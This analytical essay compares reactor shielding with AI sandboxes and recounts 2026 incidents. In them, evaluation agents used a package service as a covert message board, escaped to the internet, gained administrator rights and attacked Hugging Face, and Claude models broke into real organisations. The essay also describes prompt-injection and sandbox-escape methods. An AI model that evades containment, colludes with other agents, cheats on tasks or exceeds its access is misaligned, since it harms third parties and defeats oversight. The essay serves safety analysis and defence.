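In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it applies for customers, so containment depended more on the sandbox. Each run had its own isolated virtual computer. Agents in different runs had to work separately, and none had a direct internet connection.

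They did need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach a package service it hosted, which could fetch packages from the internet. This service was the equivalent of a penetration in a reactor shield. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, on 21 July, it described the environment as highly isolated, with the service as the only permitted network access.

It became the way out. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following dates:

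| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first stray file to the package service |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin to leave messages for one another there |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | The service breaks down; OpenAI finds the intrusion, closes the known routes and rebuilds the service |
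| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the runs and blocks the evaluation |

The trouble began in training, before the ExploitGym runs, when OpenAI unintentionally gave agents some tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May, one agent left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had the file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own.

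The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their tasks. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and keys for other parts of its systems. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review of the incident by METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

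Much of the pressure on the barrier came from difficult tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A sandbox designer therefore can't count on an agent to stop once it has what it needs.

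#### Shared credentials and leftover material

Many of the sandboxes used the same credentials for the package service, which was convenient because every agent needed packages. The barriers between these sandboxes were intact, but an agent in one could use the shared service to write a file that an agent in another could read, without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents used the same credentials as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

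Material left behind by runs that had already ended saved later agents a great deal of work. The messages included methods for reaching the internet, and on 10 July one agent posted 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials it had found in public. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier break-in still in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator rights without repeating the break-in.

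OpenAI's rebuild on 6 July wiped the server and erased the first message board, but the agents that started the second board had learned from training as well as from messages. They ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were available. In that training, the model was sometimes rewarded for probing its surroundings, and it probed more often as one training run went on. As with activated steel, the change in the model remained after the rebuild.

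#### The warnings

OpenAI had three chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face. The first came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. The second was the alert on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

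The third was the breakdown of the service on 4 July, apparently from the volume of the agents' activity. Responders then found unauthorised accounts and programs, took the service offline, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the routes they knew about. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the incident as damage to one service and restarted the evaluations once they had repaired it.

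The repair blocked three requests to outside addresses on 6 July, but an agent reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The *Mutsu*'s designer had received a clear warning and did not change the drawings. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the problem worked in a different part of the company from those who decided whether to restart.

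OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with knowledge of this incident. A test on the same incident cannot show how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

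#### Containment changes

The alert came at about noon UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In between, agents took administrator control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research network. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then removed the research sandboxes' access to the package service and initially blocked all their outgoing traffic.

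Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still in light use.

The permanent changes prohibit a high-risk run from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, although it can use a controlled store of web content when the work requires it. Model-written code runs in a virtual machine behind two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that a single failure should not open a way out. Neither the run nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.

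OpenAI's monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had let the run continue before this was settled. New rules also set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

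OpenAI concludes more broadly that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet". OpenAI's environments change quickly, and a gap can come from a mistake or from several harmless-looking changes made over days or weeks. The company therefore plans to have its own models attack the barriers continuously. Palisades had no such routine checks on its absorber panels.

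The advice is sound, but the incident supports a slightly different version of it. The agents relied heavily on previously unknown flaws in the package service, which OpenAI does not trace to recent changes in its own settings. Repeating an old checklist would have missed these flaws, but an attack by another model might have found them, though only if that model was at least as capable as the ones inside.

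Most of the evidence about these safeguards comes from OpenAI and the advisers it engaged, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood reviewers did not cover whether the safeguards or planned repairs would work. Their review is good independent evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot confirm that the new barriers work.

### Anthropic's three incidents

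After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the six runs count as three incidents.

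The intended barrier was a test environment with no internet connection, run by an outside company, Irregular. Inside it, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional companies' computers. Anthropic told the model that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

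In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in, obtaining passwords and several hundred rows of data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

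The way out was already open, so no agent had to break out. The agents then used basic techniques and well-known weaknesses. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI's case, where the models needed previously unknown flaws to get past controls that were at least partly working.

Anthropic mentions no outside warning before its review. The earliest incident dates from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. But Anthropic's own records of the models' reasoning would have given anyone reading them at the time cause to check the connection. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was not real. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

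Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the runs live, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and started contacting the organisations on 27 July. It has promised wider monitoring of its evaluation records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on the outside firms it uses.

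Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a fair account of how the barrier failed, but it explains less about the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real, sometimes reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The company also thinks a prompt specifying which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays of a later attack by Mythos 5, an explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped the model, which offers some support for this view. A clear prompt would probably have helped, but it would have been a much weaker barrier than disconnecting the network cable.

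### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude found a connection on a machine that should have been offline, used it and broke into somebody's system. This is not the barrier's failure rate, because the barrier failed whenever such a machine was online, whether or not Claude noticed.

Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but does not say in how many a route was actually open by mistake. The six runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation therefore do not show how reliable the barrier was. If a route was open in 3,000 runs, the barrier failed in about 2 per cent of all runs, and Claude broke in once in every 500 of those failures. If a route was open in 300, the barrier failed in about 0.2 per cent, and Claude broke in once in every 50.

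The six runs are also not independent. Four came from a single scenario with an unluckily chosen company name, and the count would probably have been higher if Anthropic had run that scenario more often. All six stemmed from one misunderstanding. An engineer could reasonably count six runs, three incidents or one cause, but counting causes is the most useful for deciding what to repair.

The total also depends on the search. Anthropic published its results a week after starting, too soon for people to have read so many records closely. Software presumably did much of the reading and may have missed less obvious cases.

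### How each barrier weakened

The three cases spread unevenly across the four ways in which a barrier can weaken.

| | *Mutsu* | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost protection | No | Some safeguards deliberately off | Some safeguards deliberately off |
| New openings | No, the gap was in the design | Yes, agents made their own | An open connection, of unknown age |
| Stronger source | No, the reactor was at 1.4 per cent | Probably | Not needed |
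| Mistaken belief | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main cause |

Only OpenAI's barrier clearly weakened over the period. Between May and July, agents used a permitted service as a message board, then as a route to the internet, and then gained administrator rights on it.

A stronger source probably contributed, since OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same evaluations, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. This suggests that the sandbox held much better against Sol than against the research model, though a proper comparison would also need the number of runs each model had. OpenAI's later hundredfold comparison suggests that the safeguards it had left off also mattered.

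Anthropic's case is closer to the *Mutsu*. In both, the gap did not come from wear, and the barrier was not what the people in charge believed it to be. Anthropic does not say when the machines went online, so the gap may have existed from the first run or appeared later. Testing the connection before each set of runs would have caught it either way.

The mistaken belief is the only weakness common to all three accidents, partly because weaknesses that operators know about rarely lead to an accident report. When operators know that a barrier is weak, they usually repair it or stop relying on it, as several plants did with their Boraflex panels.

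### How common such failures are

These three cases don't show how often barriers fail. They are on record because something went wrong, somebody noticed, and an organisation published the details. Nakao mentions two other civilian nuclear ships, the American *Savannah* and the German *Otto Hahn*, that completed their research voyages. One leaking shield among three ships would be a poor basis for a failure rate, even if all three had used the same design.

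The record of AI sandbox failures depends even more on who has looked for them. A radiation alarm revealed the *Mutsu*'s leak within four days of the reactor's start. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and would have for longer if OpenAI had not published its own. OpenAI found further cases when it searched. In May, agents in unrelated research had used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face, and agents in other evaluations had got into a few accounts on outside services.

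A company that has reported no incidents may have better sandboxes than OpenAI and Anthropic, or it may never have searched its records. Judging companies by their published incidents would make the most careful investigators look the least safe. Reports could also rise sharply while barriers were improving, because more companies had started to check.

Estimating the true rate would require a random sample, as it would for fuel pools. A company would have to pick sandboxes at random, including ones nobody suspects, test the routes out of each, and publish how many it tested and how many it found open.

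## Arguments for and against the comparison

Reactor shields and AI sandboxes have failed in some of the same ways. But an AI agent, unlike a neutron, can read, remember and plan. Such differences could make experience with shields useless or falsely reassuring to AI developers.

### The practical case

The case for the comparison rests more on how the barriers are operated than on physics. Reactors and AI agents both need several layers of containment, because any one layer may fail. Neither can be sealed completely, because a reactor needs pipes and cables and an agent needs data and software. Operators have to inspect the barrier in use, because a material sample or a copied test environment may differ from it in an important way. People sometimes have to go inside, so both barriers need rules for entry. Anyone who keeps something hazardous and useful behind a barrier for years will have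 these needs.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, bases its argument for layers on the stages of an agent's work. If an attacker plants false information in what the agent reads, a check on the agent's actions cannot fully undo the damage. Even an agent that reads reliably still needs limits on what it may do. The survey therefore treats the safeguards as complementary and warns designers against choosing one in place of another.

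A good barrier also works however the thing behind it behaves. *Containment Verification* gives the example of control rods that fall into a reactor by gravity when operators lose active control. Most AI safety methods depend on some property of the model, such as how well its training worked, but the paper proves that its policy holds whatever the model produces. Concrete also slows neutrons whether or not the reactor is operating normally. However, the proof only covers actions that somebody thought to forbid in the policy.

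### How much to ask of containment

Turchin models AI confinement on a nuclear plant and lists about 30 separate measures. Even if each measure failed 90 per cent of the time, all of them would fail together only about 4 per cent of the time, provided the failures were independent. Turchin concludes that such a system might hold an AI of roughly human ability for a limited number of uses, but would probably not hold a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Its main value would be in stopping a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence. Turchin also worries that owners who trust an elaborate confinement system will run more dangerous experiments inside it.

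A stronger position makes containment the main strategy and treats alignment as a long-term project. Its supporters argue that even partial containment gives people more time, while a partly aligned AI could still be catastrophic. Some worry that a clever AI would persuade people to release it, so supporters propose that the staff who talk to it should have no power to let it out.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) also puts containment first. It compares alignment to education, which reduces crime but never ends it, and points out that no country protects nuclear warheads just by educating the soldiers who guard them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) set a similar priority in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, though they are more sceptical and reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They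 expect extra money to do more good in control (their word for the security of AI agents) than in alignment.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* draws too sharp a contrast between partial containment and partial alignment. A model escapes only if it tries and succeeds, so training that halves the number of attempts helps as much as a sandbox that halves their success rate. The paper also asserts that alignment becomes less reliable as models grow stronger, but in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, attacks on outsiders rose with Mythos 5 and then fell in later Claude models.

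A better reason to invest in containment is that it may fail for different reasons than other safety techniques do. Dung and Mai argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a safety technique is especially valuable if it doesn't share its weaknesses with the others, even if it fails more often. They compare only ways of training and designing models, but name monitoring among the approaches that could complement them. One weakness on their list, an unwillingness to pay for safety, could easily affect containment too, since a company in a hurry may skimp on both training and sandboxing.

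### Agents can look for gaps

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an AI agent can test one route after another and use what it learns, which a neutron cannot do.

A duct that passes one neutron in 10,000 today will pass the same share tomorrow, whereas an AI agent may get better at finding a way out of a sandbox. Suppose that one of 10,000 possible routes out is open. An agent that tried routes at random and forgot the results would need 10,000 attempts on average. If it kept a list of the routes it had tried, it would need about 5,000. But if each error message let it rule out half of the remaining routes, it would need at most 14. After that, it could send everything through the open route and tell other agents where to find it.

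People who attack software can also combine openings, using one to create the next, which neutrons cannot do. Willison describes how the security firm Parameter Labs broke out of the restricted frame in which ChatGPT displays small web applications. Code in the frame could send a message to an on-screen mathematics keyboard on the surrounding page. The keyboard inserted whatever it received, so the attackers could add a new, unrestricted frame. The page accepted scripts from only a few websites, but one was YouTube, and a YouTube service could return a script of the attackers' choosing. A signed-in user who opened a shared link could then lose private data. OpenAI closed the hole and paid a $5,000 reward.

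The best reply is that shield designers already have to assume that radiation will pass through every gap. Close to a reactor, billions of neutrons a second can enter a hole one centimetre across. Neutrons don't search for gaps, but there are enough of them to take every open path at once. Designers therefore look for the gaps themselves and don't count on a duct being hard to find. Sandbox designers can do the same without believing that agents behave like neutrons.

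That reply covers gaps that already exist, but it helps much less with an agent that finds an unknown flaw or uses a package service as a message board, because no drawing would show those routes. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a post from the security company Trail of Bits, which found that GPT 5.6-Cyber often defeated an ordinary virtual machine. The company attributes this to the amount of software that an agent can attack, and notes that even running the machine with a display adds to it. The equivalent for a shield would be a wall with thousands of small fittings, any of which might be hollow.

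### The source can change

A shield's designer knows the reactor's maximum power and can calculate how many neutrons it will produce. An AI developer may put a much more capable model into the same sandbox a few months later and have no reliable way to measure the difference.

Developers also give agents more access as their trust in them grows. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The article divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, and says that the likelihood has fallen while the possible damage keeps growing. If the likelihood falls tenfold while the possible damage grows a hundredfold, the expected loss is ten times higher.

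Turchin proposes limiting the source. A power reactor runs at a steady level instead of letting its chain reaction grow, and Turchin suggests that AI might likewise have a safe operating level. Turchin estimates this level at roughly the ability of ten people working together and considers anything above a thousand people unsafe. Turchin calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, and no instrument measures an AI's ability in units of people. A model can also be much better than a person at finding software flaws and worse at something else, so it may not have a single level of ability.

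A more modest version of the idea is workable. When the vessel of the High Flux Isotope Reactor became brittle, its operators cut the maximum power by 15 per cent. Similarly, a developer with doubts about a sandbox can run a weaker model in it, or remove some of the agent's access, until engineers have improved the sandbox.

Security specialists disagree about how much the models' capability, the equivalent of source strength in the analogy, mattered in the 2026 incidents. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped a sandbox like OpenAI's. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe says that basic, known practices such as better sandboxing would have stopped the incidents, but he limits this claim to the abilities of current models, "or maybe three months ago". Kapoor and Narayanan take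 a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but that securing more capable agents is an unsolved research problem.

If Ptacek is right, the main problem in the OpenAI case was a weak sandbox, comparable to a shield that is too thin. The agents' use of previously unknown flaws counts against this, though such flaws may have been easy to find. Rerunning the evaluation with an older model in the original sandbox would help settle the question.

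### Dose has a unit and a limit

Radiation dose is measured in sieverts and workers have an annual dose limit, so a health physicist can check whether a wall is good enough by measuring the dose behind it. AI developers have no unit for measuring containment and no agreed level of acceptable leakage.

A unit would be hard to devise because the harm from leaked data does not scale with its quantity the way harm from radiation scales with dose. A filter that cut an agent's outgoing data from a gigabyte to a kilobyte would reduce it a millionfold, the same factor as six tenth-value layers of shielding. A worker who receives a millionth of a dangerous dose is safe, but a kilobyte can hold about 30 encryption keys of a common 32-byte type, any of which might unlock the rest of a company's data.

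Other branches of security have the same difficulty. Buck Shlegeris, who works on measures meant to hold even if an AI tries to defeat them, compares several fields in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* He finds no systematic way to judge whether protection against disloyal employees is sufficient, and believes that organisations rely on checklists, common sense and some mock attacks. Computer security's methods are not much better. Safety engineering, which is used for chemical plants and aircraft, has the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail, but it mostly deals with accidents.

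Adversarial risk analysis, an obscure field, does produce numbers. It uses game theory to plan defences against an opponent who responds to them, and Los Angeles airport apparently used it to randomise its security patrols. Shlegeris considers it most useful for uniform, well-understood problems, as with patrol boats of known speed, but developers know much less about what an AI might try.

AI developers can run a test that a bank can't run on its tellers. Shlegeris suggests training a model to perform a harmful task, such as writing code with a hidden flaw, to see how good it can get. A developer could measure escapes the same way and report the rate for a given model, sandbox and number of attempts. That rate would be less general than a sievert, which means the same at every reactor, and somebody would still have to choose a limit.

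### The useful output has to get out

A reactor's useful output is easier to separate from its hazard than an AI agent's. A biological shield can block all but a millionth of the neutrons without losing anything useful, because the plant's product is heat. In a pressurised water reactor, the heat passes through thin metal tubes into a separate loop of water, while the radioactive coolant stays behind. An AI agent's useful and dangerous outputs are both text and commands, so no equivalent material can let one through and block the other. Turchin concedes that a very well isolated AI would be "rather useless" except for abstract mathematical problems.

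Research reactors are a closer match because some, including the High Flux Isotope Reactor, supply beams of neutrons to experiments, so the hazard is also the product. The beam leaves through an opening made for it and enters a separately shielded area, where another barrier stops the neutrons the experiment doesn't use. An AI developer can similarly hold an agent's work where it can't take effect until someone has checked it. This suits work that is easy to check. Turchin mentions theorem proving, where a wrong answer does little harm because people can test the proof afterwards.

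The comparison doesn't suit an agent that has to act at once. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes this problem with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software that runs it.

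Such software has to restrict both which destinations an agent can reach and what it does there. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that had permission to use a gym's booking service. The permission specified which part of the service the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI treats these as separate controls, with sandboxing for the first and "bounded authority" for the second. It also wants authority to narrow each time one agent passes a task to another. Shielding has no counterpart to bounded authority, because neutrons are not given any authority that they could misuse.

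This objection greatly weakens the comparison for ordinary office agents, which are useful mainly because of their connections to the outside world. It has less force for training and dangerous tests, where few outputs need to reach the outside world.

### Copies of one model

Shlegeris explains why a check that works with employees fails with AI. If one employee in a hundred were dishonest and a second employee, chosen at random, checked each piece of work, both would be dishonest only about once in 10,000 times. It is very unlikely that 90 per cent of a large company's staff are spies, but quite possible that every copy of a model would deceive its developer in the same circumstances. A copy that reviews another copy's work may then approve what it should stop.

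All neutrons are alike, so engineers can measure how a few behave and calculate what trillions will do. Identical copies of a model offer some of the same advantage, because a fault that testers find in one copy is probably present in all of them, and the developer can correct them all together.

Identical copies of a model also share its flaws, so they tend to fail together. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and a company runs 100 copies. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. With 100 unrelated systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, but hardly ever would more than a few be. The company running copies will therefore have trouble less often but on a much larger scale, and a barrier that can stop one misbehaving agent may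 be no use against a hundred.

Turchin proposes running several AI systems with different designs on the same task and raising an alarm if one disagrees strongly with the rest. This reduces the danger to the extent that the designs really differ, and systems trained on much the same data may not differ enough.

Agents can also become alike by communicating. Cryptographer Matthew Green, who reviews the debate in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), pays particular attention to this. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines replacing the package store where OpenAI's agents left one another instructions with email or shared documents, and replacing the training runs with people's personal agents. These would be the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. Each sandbox could then work as designed while the worm spread through channels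 that the sandboxes' owners had deliberately left open.

Green identifies a real limit of the shielding comparison. A telephone line between two well-shielded reactors on one site does not make them more dangerous, but the safety of an agent's sandbox depends partly on who else can write to what the agent reads.

### What remains after a leak

Activated material becomes less radioactive on a fixed schedule, whereas a leaked password works until somebody cancels it, and a stolen copy of a model's weights works for as long as anyone keeps it.

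Turchin also argues that nuclear contamination diminishes with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI could gain resources and become harder to stop. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) classes a full escape of this kind as still hypothetical, unlike break-ins and break-outs, which have happened.

People can also spread AI models deliberately. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that moving fuel, equipment and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. They write about nuclear weapons, but this difference applies to reactors too. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares the consequences of AI and nuclear technology rather than their physics, also treats the speed of diffusion as the key difference.

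For passwords and similar credentials, there is a good reply. A plant has to wait nearly 18 years for cobalt-60 to fall tenfold, but an administrator can cancel a password in seconds. Developers can also give credentials an expiry date, which is better than radioactive decay because they choose the lifetime. If a password expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day cannot use it, even if nobody noticed the theft.

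Developers can go further and keep the credential out of the sandbox. Willison describes a product called Deno Sandbox, where the program sees only a meaningless placeholder. When the program sends a request to an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key. Code that steals the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere, although it can still misuse the approved service while it runs. The method resembles activation control because the designer leaves out what would cause trouble later.

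Cancelling an account does not erase stolen weights from somebody else's disk, and the weights do not decay over time as radioactive material does. The comparison with a shield is misleading here because it suggests that small leaks are tolerable. A shield that lets through one neutron in a million is excellent, but a company would lose control of its model after a single successful theft, even if it had prevented 999,999 other attempts.

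### Software is quicker to repair

The last major difference is that AI barriers are easier to repair and replace than neutron shields, so ageing would hardly matter if developers renewed them every day. Engineers needed about four years to repair the *Mutsu*'s shield, and a plant owner cannot easily replace the concrete around an old reactor vessel. A developer can delete a sandbox and build a new one in an afternoon, or install one correction on thousands of machines.

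A new sandbox can still have known flaws. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package service in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Green also reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The company had already announced stricter network limits by then. Most networks need DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, so it is an easy opening to overlook.

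A quick repair can also obstruct the next one. Willison describes an attack in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Claude Code into running a malicious file. Rehberger says the attack worked about 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode, the automatic check on its actions, blocked the command after allowing the program to start. Rehberger says the safety mechanism itself can become part of the failure.

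Software is still much easier to repair than shielding. A reactor operator who finds a badly placed duct may have to live with it for decades, while a software team has no physical reason to wait. Software repairs are usually delayed because nobody has noticed the fault, or because the people who noticed it cannot stop the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and they now recommend organisational changes alongside technical research.

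### Guards, employees and hackers

Klyman and Piliero argue that no single analogy for AI is complete, and mention Cambridge researchers who proposed 55 analogies. The most serious objection to the shielding comparison is that AI agents can act like opponents, so a field that deals with human opponents may be a better guide for at least part of the problem.

Nuclear plants use different methods for neutrons and for intruders. Shlegeris quotes NRC rules that require a plant to withstand a determined assault by well-trained attackers, perhaps with help from an employee. Inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a model of the site. Then a mock force tries to reach the safety equipment while the plant's guards try to stop it. A test in which a model is told to break out of its sandbox is more like this exercise than like a neutron measurement. Still, Shlegeris suspects that physical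 security has no general method that AI developers could borrow.

Physical security applies most directly to protecting the building, the hardware and the stored weights from people. It is a poorer model for containing an AI agent, because the agent can send a file without passing a guard.

Computer security is a closer analogy for AI containment than neutron shielding is, because it too deals with people attacking software. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, with memory corruption, a classic way to take over a program through its input. It also compares the search for prompts that defeat a model's safety training with the search for unknown software flaws.

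Shlegeris agrees that computer security is directly relevant to sandboxes, but considers security engineers' way of thinking a poor fit for the model itself. They usually study systems made of parts they understand, and look for unexpected interactions between those parts. An AI deployment has few parts at that level, and one of them, the model, is poorly understood.

Shlegeris considers protection against insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access, the closest match for containing an agent that already has legitimate access. Employers and AI developers both have to weigh productivity against risk with every permission they grant. Some companies manage this trade-off by mediating their engineers' maintenance access. Krebs on Security (2026) also says that agents blur the line between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat.

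Shlegeris lists some ways AI is easier to supervise than staff. It can't go home and talk to colleagues in private, and its developer can test it repeatedly with fake opportunities to misbehave. Shlegeris also says AIs cannot take actions their developers don't know about. The OpenAI incident shows that this is true only in a weak sense, because the company had records of what its agents did, but for weeks the people in charge did not understand those records.

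The following division is an inference from these arguments:

| Part of the problem | Best model | What shielding adds |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders trying to steal weights or gain access | Physical and computer security | Very little |
| An agent trying to break out | Computer security, with mock attacks | Attention to paths around the layers |
| An agent misusing access it was given | Insider threats | Very little |
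| People maintaining the barrier | Insider threats and entry control | Warning that maintenance can raise the hazard |
| A barrier that weakens without an attack | Shielding and inspection | Long records of slow change |
| Material left after a run | Computer security | Limiting it at the design stage |

The last three rows are the strongest grounds for keeping the comparison, because each barrier was weaker than people thought before anything tested it. No opponent caused these weaknesses, although security specialists naturally concentrate on one. Nobody attacked the Carborundum at Palisades, half of Claude Code's command-line users wrote permanent permissions without an opponent persuading them to, and the machines in Anthropic's three incidents were online because of a misunderstanding.

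Computer security already has remedies for this, such as regular reviews of who has access. The shielding record adds several decades of evidence about how such reviews go wrong. Plants measured coupons that were wetter than the panels, trusted a water test that missed the damage, and used forecasts whose assumptions nobody had checked. An engineer reviewing sandboxes could make mistakes of the same kind even if no AI agent tried to cause them.
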